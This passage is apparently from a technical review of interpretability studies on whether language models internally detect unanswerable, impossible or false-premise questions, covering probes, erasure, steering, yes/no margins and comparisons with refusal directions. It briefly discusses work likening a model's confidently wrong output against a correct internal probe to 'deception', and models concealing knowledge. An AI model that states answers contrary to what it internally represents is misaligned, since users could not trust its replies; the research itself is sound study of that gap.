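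To test whether Flan-UL2 used the information, the researchers altered its last-layer state at the first step of the reply. They made the smallest change that would stop any linear probe from separating answerable SQuAD questions from unanswerable ones. The F1 score of the replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and the accuracy figures imply that correct abstention fell from about 33% of the unanswerable questions to about 18%. The model was therefore using something in the erased part of the state. However, general damage to the model may explain some of the change, because accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, and the researchers compared the result with no erasure rather than with erasing an unrelated direction. The test also covers only one model and one dataset.

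### How well a probe works on new questions

A probe that had learned a quirk of one dataset would fail on another. Slobodkin and colleagues tested each probe on the other two datasets, and the scores dropped but stayed well above the first-layer baseline. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Each MuSiQue question appeared once with a sufficient passage and once with an insufficient one, so the wording of the question alone could not reveal whether the passage was sufficient.

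In the study by Lavi and colleagues, probes did worse on a new dataset mostly because the original threshold no longer fit. Flawed questions still tended to score higher than sound ones, but all the scores had shifted. In Llama-3-8B, a direction found on MuSiQue detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions with its original threshold, but 78.1% after the researchers reset the threshold using labelled SQuAD questions. Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of request would need labelled examples of that kind.

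Probes transfer less well from one kind of flaw to another. SelfAware is a dataset that mixes trivia with questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Kamiński and colleagues trained probes that separated the trivia from the unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but the same probes performed close to chance on mathematics problems with a flaw, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.57. The result changed with the layer and with corrections for word choice, so the researchers leave open whether models represent the two kinds of flaw separately. Lavi and colleagues tested transfer to SelfAware instead, by applying their passage-based directions to it. With new thresholds, these scored an F1 of 71 to 79, but only 59 to 62 on a set of forum questions with false premises.

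The probes failed more completely in conversations. In another test by Kamiński and colleagues, a user revealed a task one detail at a time, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information to start. Probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested, at the layers where such probes normally work best. They classified the request as complete too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. A probe for unanswerable questions therefore needs further tests before it can serve as a general detector of flawed requests.

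### Comparing probes with replies

An informal experiment posted online in July 2026 tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 3,369 SelfAware questions, about 31% of which are unanswerable. A logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy by layer 15, about halfway through the model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing scores 50% even though most of the questions are answerable. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

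The experiment also scored each question along a direction like the one in the worked example, with higher scores for questions that looked more answerable.

| Type of question | Model's reply | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | 1.43 |
| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | 1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

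The model was reluctant to abstain, and its abstentions also hardly depended on whether a question had an answer. It abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), slightly more often than on unanswerable ones. If each abstention is treated as a prediction that the question is unanswerable, the model's balanced accuracy is 48.5%, slightly below chance. A general instruction to abstain more often would therefore not fix the problem.

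The answerable questions are trivia, and an 8-billion-parameter model does not know the answers to many of them. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to those, even though it counts as a mistake here. Some of the replies to unanswerable questions may also have been reasonable, since a short discussion of whether mathematics is invented or discovered is better than a refusal.

In the model's hidden states, the unanswerable questions that it answered looked more unanswerable than those on which it abstained, with an average score of −1.82 against −1.47. Slobodkin and colleagues had found the opposite. In their plots of hidden states, the unanswerable questions that their models answered lay between the answerable questions and the correctly rejected ones, as if the signal were weaker in the failures. The post suggests that some of the SelfAware questions are silly and prompt silly replies. Another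 possibility is that philosophical questions and matters of opinion differ most from trivia and also invite an answer. The difference of 0.35 is only about a third of the spread within each group, so neither explanation needs to account for much.

This is also weak evidence for a general claim. It covers one model and one dataset, and a small model with 3 billion parameters decided which replies were abstentions. The experimenters checked 15 of its decisions by hand. The probe's 97.4% may partly reflect differences in word choice between the two halves of SelfAware.

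Lavi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Both the replies and the probes used the same prompt, which told the models they could abstain. The gap between detection and abstention was largest on RepLiQA, a dataset of passages that people wrote specially and that do not appear on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. Llama-3-8B abstained on 41.9% of the unanswerable questions and Gemma-3-12B on 33.1%, while the directions in their hidden states detected 96.1% and 90.7%.

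The gap was much smaller elsewhere. The table shows macro-average F1, the mean of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, so both needless abstention and missed flaws lower the score.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: replies | Llama-3-8B: direction | Gemma-3-12B: replies | Gemma-3-12B: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 96.4 | 62.3 | 89.0 |
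| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 |

When the prompt allowed abstention, Gemma's replies separated the questions about as well as the direction did on Natural Questions, and better on MuSiQue. Llama's replies did worse than the direction on every dataset, though by less than 8 points on three of the four. One added instruction therefore removes much of the know-act gap that these two models have under ordinary prompts, but it does not always work, as the RepLiQA results show. Wrong labels also limit how high any score can go. The researchers examined 100 of the direction's errors and judged the dataset to be wrong in 26.

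Probes can also track recognition while a model reasons. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems, using hidden states from throughout the written reasoning. For each new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the five models reasoned, passing 80% by the end in most of them. Yet most of the models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems. The later states are less informative about hidden recognition than the earlier ones, because if the model has already written that a quantity seems to be missing, the probe may just be picking up that sentence.

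### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

A related group of studies uses the same method to predict whether the model is about to answer correctly. Answerability depends only on the question and any passage that comes with it, so the label is the same for every model, but correctness also depends on the model. For example, a question about an obscure actor's birth year has an answer, but a small model will probably get it wrong, so the right reply from that model is "I don't know", whereas the right reply to the cotangent question is that no value exists.

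Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether hidden states predict correct answers in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each trivia question, let the model answer, and used the difference between the average states for correct and incorrect answers as a direction. Scored from the halfway point, as in the worked example, this direction predicted correct answers to new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64.

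Part of this success comes from detecting which questions are hard for any model. A classifier given only the question's text did slightly better than the direction on trivia in five of the six models. The direction did better on other subjects. For example, on questions about which country a city is in, the trivia direction predicted whether the models would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, against 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. On grade-school mathematics problems, neither was much better than guessing.

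Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them to answer. The questions that produced this reply scored low along the direction, below most of the questions the models answered incorrectly. In these models, then, abstention did follow an internal signal of the model's chance of success. This fits the suggestion that Llama 3.1 8B abstained on many SelfAware trivia questions because it didn't know the answers.

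Correctness becomes harder to predict when the model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, before it began to work on mathematics problems. As effort went from low to high, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form that the linear probe could not extract. Some decline is unsurprising, because the state before the first token cannot contain the results of later reasoning.

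In the same study, probes predicted how difficult school mathematics competition problems were for students better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate (1 would be a perfect match). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the comparison accounted for question difficulty.

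A probe for correctness is therefore a poor substitute for one that detects flaws. It may give a low score to a sound question about an unfamiliar subject and a high score to a flawed question that looks routine. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that when a model produces a false answer from a familiar association, its internal processes resemble those behind a correct answer. The cotangent of −540° looks like an ordinary textbook exercise, so such a probe could give a high score to a model that answers 0 out of habit.

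## How much of the signal is truly hidden

Comparisons between probes and replies have so far given the probe an advantage. It learns from hundreds of labelled examples of the exact distinction under test, and researchers can choose its threshold to suit the data, while the model usually gets one prompt and no feedback. If flawed and sound questions also differ in wording, the probe can score well by detecting that difference. A probe that beats the replies is therefore weak evidence of hidden recognition until researchers measure how much of the same information is available in the question's text or the model's output probabilities.

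### An early comparison of probes and outputs

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, raised this problem for factual questions. They compared the probability that two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, each gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe on the model's last layer. In one example, a model favoured "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". Earlier papers had likened such cases to deception.

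The probe's advantage over the model's outputs varied by dataset. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, GPT2-XL's outputs were right 61.8% of the time and the probe was right 62.9% of the time. On CREAK, a set of true and false statements written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time and the probe was right 71.0% of the time.

The researchers then sorted the disagreements by confidence. They used "deception", without implying intent, for cases where the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. They found many of these only on CREAK. In disagreements on the other datasets, either the output or the probe usually had low confidence. The two also did well on different questions. On science exam questions, a weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output, so the output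 contained some information that the probe had missed.

In a further test, the team trained GPT2-XL itself on questions and answers, to give its outputs the same advantage as the probe. The trained model's outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the web searches. So even on CREAK, the probe's earlier lead may have come more from its training examples than from anything special about hidden states.

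### Confidence and answerability

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, made a more even comparison for unanswerable questions, using five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, Wagner took equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from SelfAware, at most 300 in total, and recorded two measures of confidence: the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. Wagner then trained one classifier on these measures and another of the same kind on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, using the same labelled questions for both.

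The classifier that used confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, while the one that used hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99. The confidence measures did not improve with model size, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had the lowest score.

Confidence was better at predicting whether models answered answerable questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. The averages for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units, show the difference.

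| Type of question | Average confidence | Average answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on trivia it got wrong. A system that abstains whenever confidence is low would treat both kinds of question alike, even though only the trivia questions have answers the user could look up.

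Much of the apparently hidden signal in these results is visible in the wording of the questions. Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words of a question without their order and nothing from a language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware. That dataset takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones can be identified by their philosophical vocabulary. The further gain from using hidden states, from 0.87 to 0.97 or more, isn't necessarily recognition either, because hidden states also reflect word order, topic and tone. The same objection applies to the probe accuracy of 97.4% in the online experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which also used SelfAware.

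Some of the models could also report answerability when asked. Wagner asked each model whether it could answer the question correctly and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

### False premises in real questions

The CREPE dataset removes most of the difference in wording between flawed and sound questions. Its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and annotators judged that about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner tested the same five models on 500 of the false-premise questions and 500 sound ones.

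| Source of the score | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the model's confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Classifier on the words of the question | 0.59 |
| Model asked whether its own answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model asked whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |
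| Hidden-state classifier trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Their hidden states distinguished the two more accurately than the wording alone did, but far less accurately than they did on SelfAware.

Asking a model about the premise worked less well than using a classifier on its hidden states in every case, though the gap is smaller than the ranges suggest. Four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 when asked directly. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which called nearly every question sound and scored 0.43. The classifier had also learned from labelled CREPE questions, whereas the models had no examples. The classifier trained on SelfAware is a fairer comparison because it had seen no CREPE questions either. It scored 0.65 to 0.70, hardly better than asking the four models directly. The hidden states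 probably contain some information about false premises that the models' outputs don't reveal, but much of the measured advantage depends on training the classifier on labelled examples of the same kind.

### The yes/no margin

Confidence in a long answer is an indirect measure of what the output contains, but a more direct measure is available when the model only has to answer yes or no. Before it chooses a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Villuri and colleagues subtract the score for NO from the score for YES and call the result the margin. If the model must choose one of the two words, it answers YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative. Anyone with access to the token scores can compute the margin without a probe.

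In a logic test, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so the margin of YES over NO was always positive. The margin still tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe on hidden states. Most of what the probe detected was therefore already in the output. The answers didn't show it because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

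To correct this, the researchers replaced zero with a fitted threshold. Their questions followed 30 logical patterns, so they fitted the threshold on 29, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, which works here because half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking largely unchanged.

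The larger Qwen models had less to correct.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Qwen3-8B's written answers were less accurate than Qwen3-4B's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were well placed.

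The position of the margins also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of five small models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking changed much less. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES to nearly everything, so post-training did not create the problem.

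These conclusions are not flawed requests, but a checking prompt has the same yes-or-no form. GPT-4o called 61.9% of Su and Cardie's clear questions ambiguous, as it would if its margins leaned towards "yes". If they do, the token scores might separate ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the answers do.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why a model gives the same answer to everything. The invented numbers below illustrate them. Each row describes a model that judges two valid and two invalid conclusions. Every margin is positive, so each model answers YES four times and is right twice.

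| Case | Margins: valid | Margins: invalid | Probe scores: valid | Probe scores: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Concealed | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Absent | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the miscalibrated case, the margins rank every valid conclusion above every invalid one, and moving the threshold from 0 to 2.5 corrects all the answers. In the concealed case, the margins have an AUROC of 0.5 and no threshold corrects all four answers, but a linear probe separates valid from invalid conclusions perfectly. Only this case fits the usual idea of hidden knowledge. In the absent case, the probe does no better than the margins.

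Real models can fall between these cases. On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but a small part of its signal was concealed. The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in that model, 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B.

The researchers found that a larger part of the signal was hidden in a task about an ant moving on a grid. Qwen3-0.6B read a list of moves and judged whether the ant ended at a stated position, and again it answered YES every time. Every false position was the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone did not show whether it was false. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. With four to six moves, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58, which is close to the absent case. The model apparently could not work out the longer routes without writing anything down.

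Some of the signal on the logic questions came from the conclusion alone. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, because many invalid conclusions were negated sentences that looked implausible on their own. Other invalid conclusions were grammatical sentences with the roles swapped. For those, removing the premises reduced the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.59, so the probe must have been using information that the model had computed from the premises.

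### Stronger baselines for correct answers

The size of the gap may also depend on how researchers measure the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. For each new multiple-choice question, they picked the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on science questions from 41.0% to 61.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 28.7% to 80.4%.

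The lower figures come from a method that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. The researcher attaches each option to the question separately, and the model's answer is the option whose words it gives the highest probability. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, labelled A, B and so on, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Lettered scoring is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it lets the model compare the options.

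A direction that beats cloze scoring would not necessarily beat lettered answers, so the choice of baseline may account for part of these gains. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, perhaps because its wrong answers are often familiar falsehoods, which models trained on human text tend to assign high probability to. But in the three smallest models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, a direction found on science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction found on TruthfulQA itself. The TruthfulQA direction may therefore partly reflect how that benchmark phrases its true answers.

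Using the science direction to choose among a model's own answers did not improve accuracy. The team generated five answers to each trivia question and chose the one that scored highest along the direction. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's ordinary answers. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have reached 46.7%.

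Villuri and colleagues found a similar result when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness in Qwen3-4B with an AUROC of 0.95, while hidden states reached 0.82. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which anyone could recognise by reading.

Other studies have measured how much hidden states add when the baseline already includes everything visible from outside:

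- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that they raised the AUROC of error detection in a Qwen and a Llama model by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database. Knowing which identifier the question named was already enough to predict most of the errors there.
- In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, token probabilities and features of the question together scored 0.681 and hidden states alone 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline gained about 0.05, so the two sources were not interchangeable despite their nearly equal scores.
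- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt.

The last of these papers gives a reason to expect small gains. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses or answers, so its late hidden states must contain that decision. An answer's correctness also depends on the world, so the model may not represent it.

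### Recall of knowledge and truth

Even a probe that beats every baseline may have detected something other than truth. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, because he was born in Honolulu, but it is using a real association between Obama and Chicago. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces some plausible city.

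The team tested this with 12,293 facts, using Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

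In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), a probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral, but from associated errors with only 0.69 and 0.63. When Llama was trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions that it had answered correctly before. Training it to refuse questions that led to associated errors raised its refusals of such questions only to 33%.

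Correct answers and associated errors look similar partly because the sorting selected errors that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states directly instead of blocking the connection. The earlier title also overstates the evidence, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The final version says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results better.

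All of these test questions were sound, so the results apply to flawed requests only by analogy. A false premise that joins two closely associated things, such as quenching and tempering, could produce nearly the same hidden states as a true one. A false premise about an unknown person might be easier to detect, but only because the name is unfamiliar.

### Whether models report their own internal states

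When a model calls a question flawed under a checking prompt, it could be reporting the internal signal that a probe detects, or it could equally be judging the question afresh. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) retested two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence that models can observe their own internal states.

In one kind of experiment, researchers score sentences along a direction in the model's hidden states and split them into two groups by score. The model sees some sentences with their group labels and has to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B can do this well above chance. However, the direction came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could succeed by noticing that one group contained sentences like "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe,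 which gave a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy then fell close to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label, and the same happened with Llama-3.1-70B. This removes the evidence that the models can observe their internal states, but it doesn't show that they can't observe any, since an arbitrary direction may play little part in their computation.

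In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a concept's direction to the hidden states and ask the model whether someone has injected a thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often detected the injection and rarely reported one when nothing had happened. But they also reported an injected thought when the researchers had only changed the prompt to say that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the models could choose between a change to the text, a change to their internal state and no change, they failed to tell the first two apart, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

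Singh and colleagues add that all of a model's computation uses hidden states, so a model can correctly report a property found there without observing itself. Labelling a film review as negative also relies on hidden states, and this is not usually called introspection. The know-act gap does not require introspection either.

### What remains for each kind of flawed request

The evidence for internal recognition is strongest when the flaw is in the text itself. Kamiński and colleagues' probes did much better than a classifier that used only word frequencies, both on mathematics problems and on questions about a supplied passage. In these cases the model can work out from the prompt that something is missing. But it is often easy to get the model to include this information in its replies, as the small gaps on three of Lavi and colleagues' four datasets showed.

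Kamiński and colleagues also found that wording alone was enough to separate questions nobody knows the answer to, such as those in SelfAware, from answerable ones. The near-perfect probe scores on these questions are therefore poor evidence of recognition. Wagner found some signs of a signal beyond wording by testing a probe trained on SelfAware on factual questions about real and invented countries, which share little vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe separated the two kinds of country with an AUROC of 0.76.

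Gemma's confidence in its answers separated invented countries from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so no probe is needed to detect them. In other tests, Wagner asked about capitals, official languages and currencies, keeping the form of the question fixed and varying only the name. Measures of output uncertainty were then close to chance or below it, at 0.42 to 0.55, while internal measures reached 0.80 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each of these tests used at most 59 groups of questions. Whether a model's output reveals that a name is unfamiliar seems to depend heavily on how the researcher builds the test.

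False premises in ordinary questions leave a moderate signal, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 on CREPE. This is higher than the wording alone gives and somewhat better than the models' own judgements, so false premises are the clearest case of partly hidden information about a flaw. They are also the kind of flaw whose recognition depends most on facts the model may never have learned.

None of these controlled comparisons included ambiguous requests or structurally impossible questions such as the cotangent of −540°.

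## What happens when the internal signal is changed

A hidden state can contain a clear sign of a flaw that has little or no effect on the reply. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y. Flawed questions have x = 1, sound questions have x = 0, and both have y = 0.5. A probe that uses x classifies every question correctly. But if the later layers produce an objection only when y exceeds 1, x has no effect and the model answers every question.

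The later layers may also use x, but too weakly. Suppose the model objects to a question when 0.2x + y exceeds 1, and this total is 0.7 for flawed questions and 0.5 for sound ones. The model then answers both. Adding 2 to x raises the totals to 1.1 and 0.9, so the model objects only to the flawed questions. Adding 5 instead raises them to 1.7 and 1.5, so it objects to both.

Steering can show whether the later layers ignore the signal x or use it weakly. If they ignore it, no change to x will alter the replies. If they use it weakly, a change of the right size will close the know-act gap, and a larger one will cause over-refusal. In their erasure test, Slobodkin and colleagues instead removed a signal and checked whether abstention fell.

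### Matched impossible and answerable questions

Du and Hu used probing and steering to study structurally impossible questions. They conclude that models represent the impossibility but fail at routing, meaning that the signal does not reach whatever produces an objection.

The researchers had a language model write 800 pairs of maths questions in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python questions in 8 categories. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has a valid answer. For example, the arcsine of 2 has no real value, while the arcsine of 0.5 does. In Python, int('abc') raises an error, while int('12') returns a number. They also balanced the lengths of the prompts, so length alone distinguished valid from flawed questions no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

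They then recorded hidden states at the end of each prompt in 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Before averaging these states, they removed the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, which they take to be topic, format and sentence structure. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, gave them 100 such directions, v₁ to v₁₀₀, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the rest. The part of a hidden state h that remains is

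R(h) = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − (h·v₂)v₂ − … − (h·v₁₀₀)v₁₀₀

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If h were (7, 2, 1) and the only direction to remove were (1, 0, 0), R(h) would be (0, 2, 1). The impossibility direction is then

d = (mᵢ − mₐ) / |mᵢ − mₐ|

where mᵢ is the average of R(h) over the impossible questions, mₐ is the average over the answerable ones, and the division gives d a length of 1.

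A new question's score is the cosine between its R(h) and d. The cosine between u and v is u·v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3).

Across the 22 combinations of model and subject, this score separated impossible from answerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.939. Values ranged from 0.841, for the smallest model on code, to 0.993, for Qwen3-32B on maths. The projection helped only a little, since the same method reached 0.907 without it.

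The average hides large differences between categories. In an earlier set of eight models, the AUROC was at least 0.999 for square roots of negative numbers and 1.000 for common divisors of irrational numbers. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.96 for inverses of non-invertible matrices, and from 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions, the category that includes the cotangent of −540°. The easiest categories may require no mathematics, because a minus sign under a root or a π in a question about common divisors can reveal the flaw. Du and Hu showed that question difficulty does not explain the result, since the same direction separated hard from easy answerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.61. But the controls they list do not include a classifier trained on the text alone. The overall figure therefore probably overstates how well the models recognise impossibilities that take some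 calculation to find.

### Comparison with refusal of harmful requests

Instruction-tuned models are already trained to refuse harmful requests. If they declined impossible questions in the same way, the impossibility direction should resemble the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Du and Hu found a mean cosine of 0.087 between the two directions (an angle of about 85°), with a range of 0.020 to 0.130.

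Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size. The measured cosines were 2 to 13 times what random directions gave, so the two directions overlap slightly, but more than chance would produce.

The overlap is small partly because the projection removed 100 directions. Without the projection, the mean cosine was 0.240, and in Gemma-3-4B it reached 0.781 on code. Du and Hu trace about 81% of this larger overlap to the removed directions and argue that it reflects shared topic and format. That is plausible, but the model computes with the whole hidden state, including those directions. The safety direction also separated impossible from answerable maths questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.834.

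Du and Hu raise the objection that the two directions were bound to differ because harmful requests and trigonometry exercises have almost nothing in common, whatever the model does with them. To address this, they built a third direction from impossible questions only, by comparing the hidden states before replies that acknowledged the problem with those before replies that gave an answer. This behaviour direction had a mean cosine of about 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety direction.

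The reply partly answers the objection. Topic cannot explain the behaviour direction, since both groups of questions are impossible maths or code. Each behaviour direction comes from only about 50 replies, and noise in so small a sample tends to lower the cosine, so the true overlap with the impossibility direction may be greater than 0.40. The safety direction is still a problem because it mixes detecting harm with deciding to refuse. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, note that other researchers have found separate representations of the two. A direction for the decision alone might be closer to the behaviour direction.

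Models also probably should not handle the cotangent question as they handle a harmful request, because the best reply is that the value is undefined, not that the model cannot help. In the four models with a behaviour direction, none of the 386 replies to impossible questions used explicit refusal language, but 184 (48%) acknowledged the problem. These models could therefore already acknowledge a problem with little use of the safety direction. The distance between the two directions does not explain why they did so for some impossible questions and answered the rest.

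Du and Hu also compared six instruction-tuned models with base models. The base models already had the impossibility direction, which detected impossible maths questions with a mean AUROC of 0.977. Its cosine with the safety direction differed between the base and tuned versions by 0.037 on average and by 0.110 at most. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, which shares the same pretraining, the difference was about 0.0001. Instruction tuning therefore created neither the signal nor its separation from the safety direction. But the base Llama model refused harmful requests too rarely for Du and Hu to confirm that its safety direction was related to refusal. For such a model, the comparison mostly shows that pretrained models represent harmful text and impossible maths differently, as the sceptic would expect.

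### Steering along the impossibility direction

Du and Hu tested whether the impossibility direction affects replies by adding a multiple of it to the hidden state each time the model produced a token. They did this on answerable questions that the model had answered normally, and counted how often it now called them invalid. They also subtracted the direction on impossible questions the model had objected to, and counted how often it now answered. Both tests used four multiples, each double the previous one, and a random direction of equal length for comparison.

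The table shows the largest effect at any dose, in percentage points above the random direction.

| Model | Maths: objects to an answerable question | Maths: answers an impossible question | Code: objects to an answerable question | Code: answers an impossible question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

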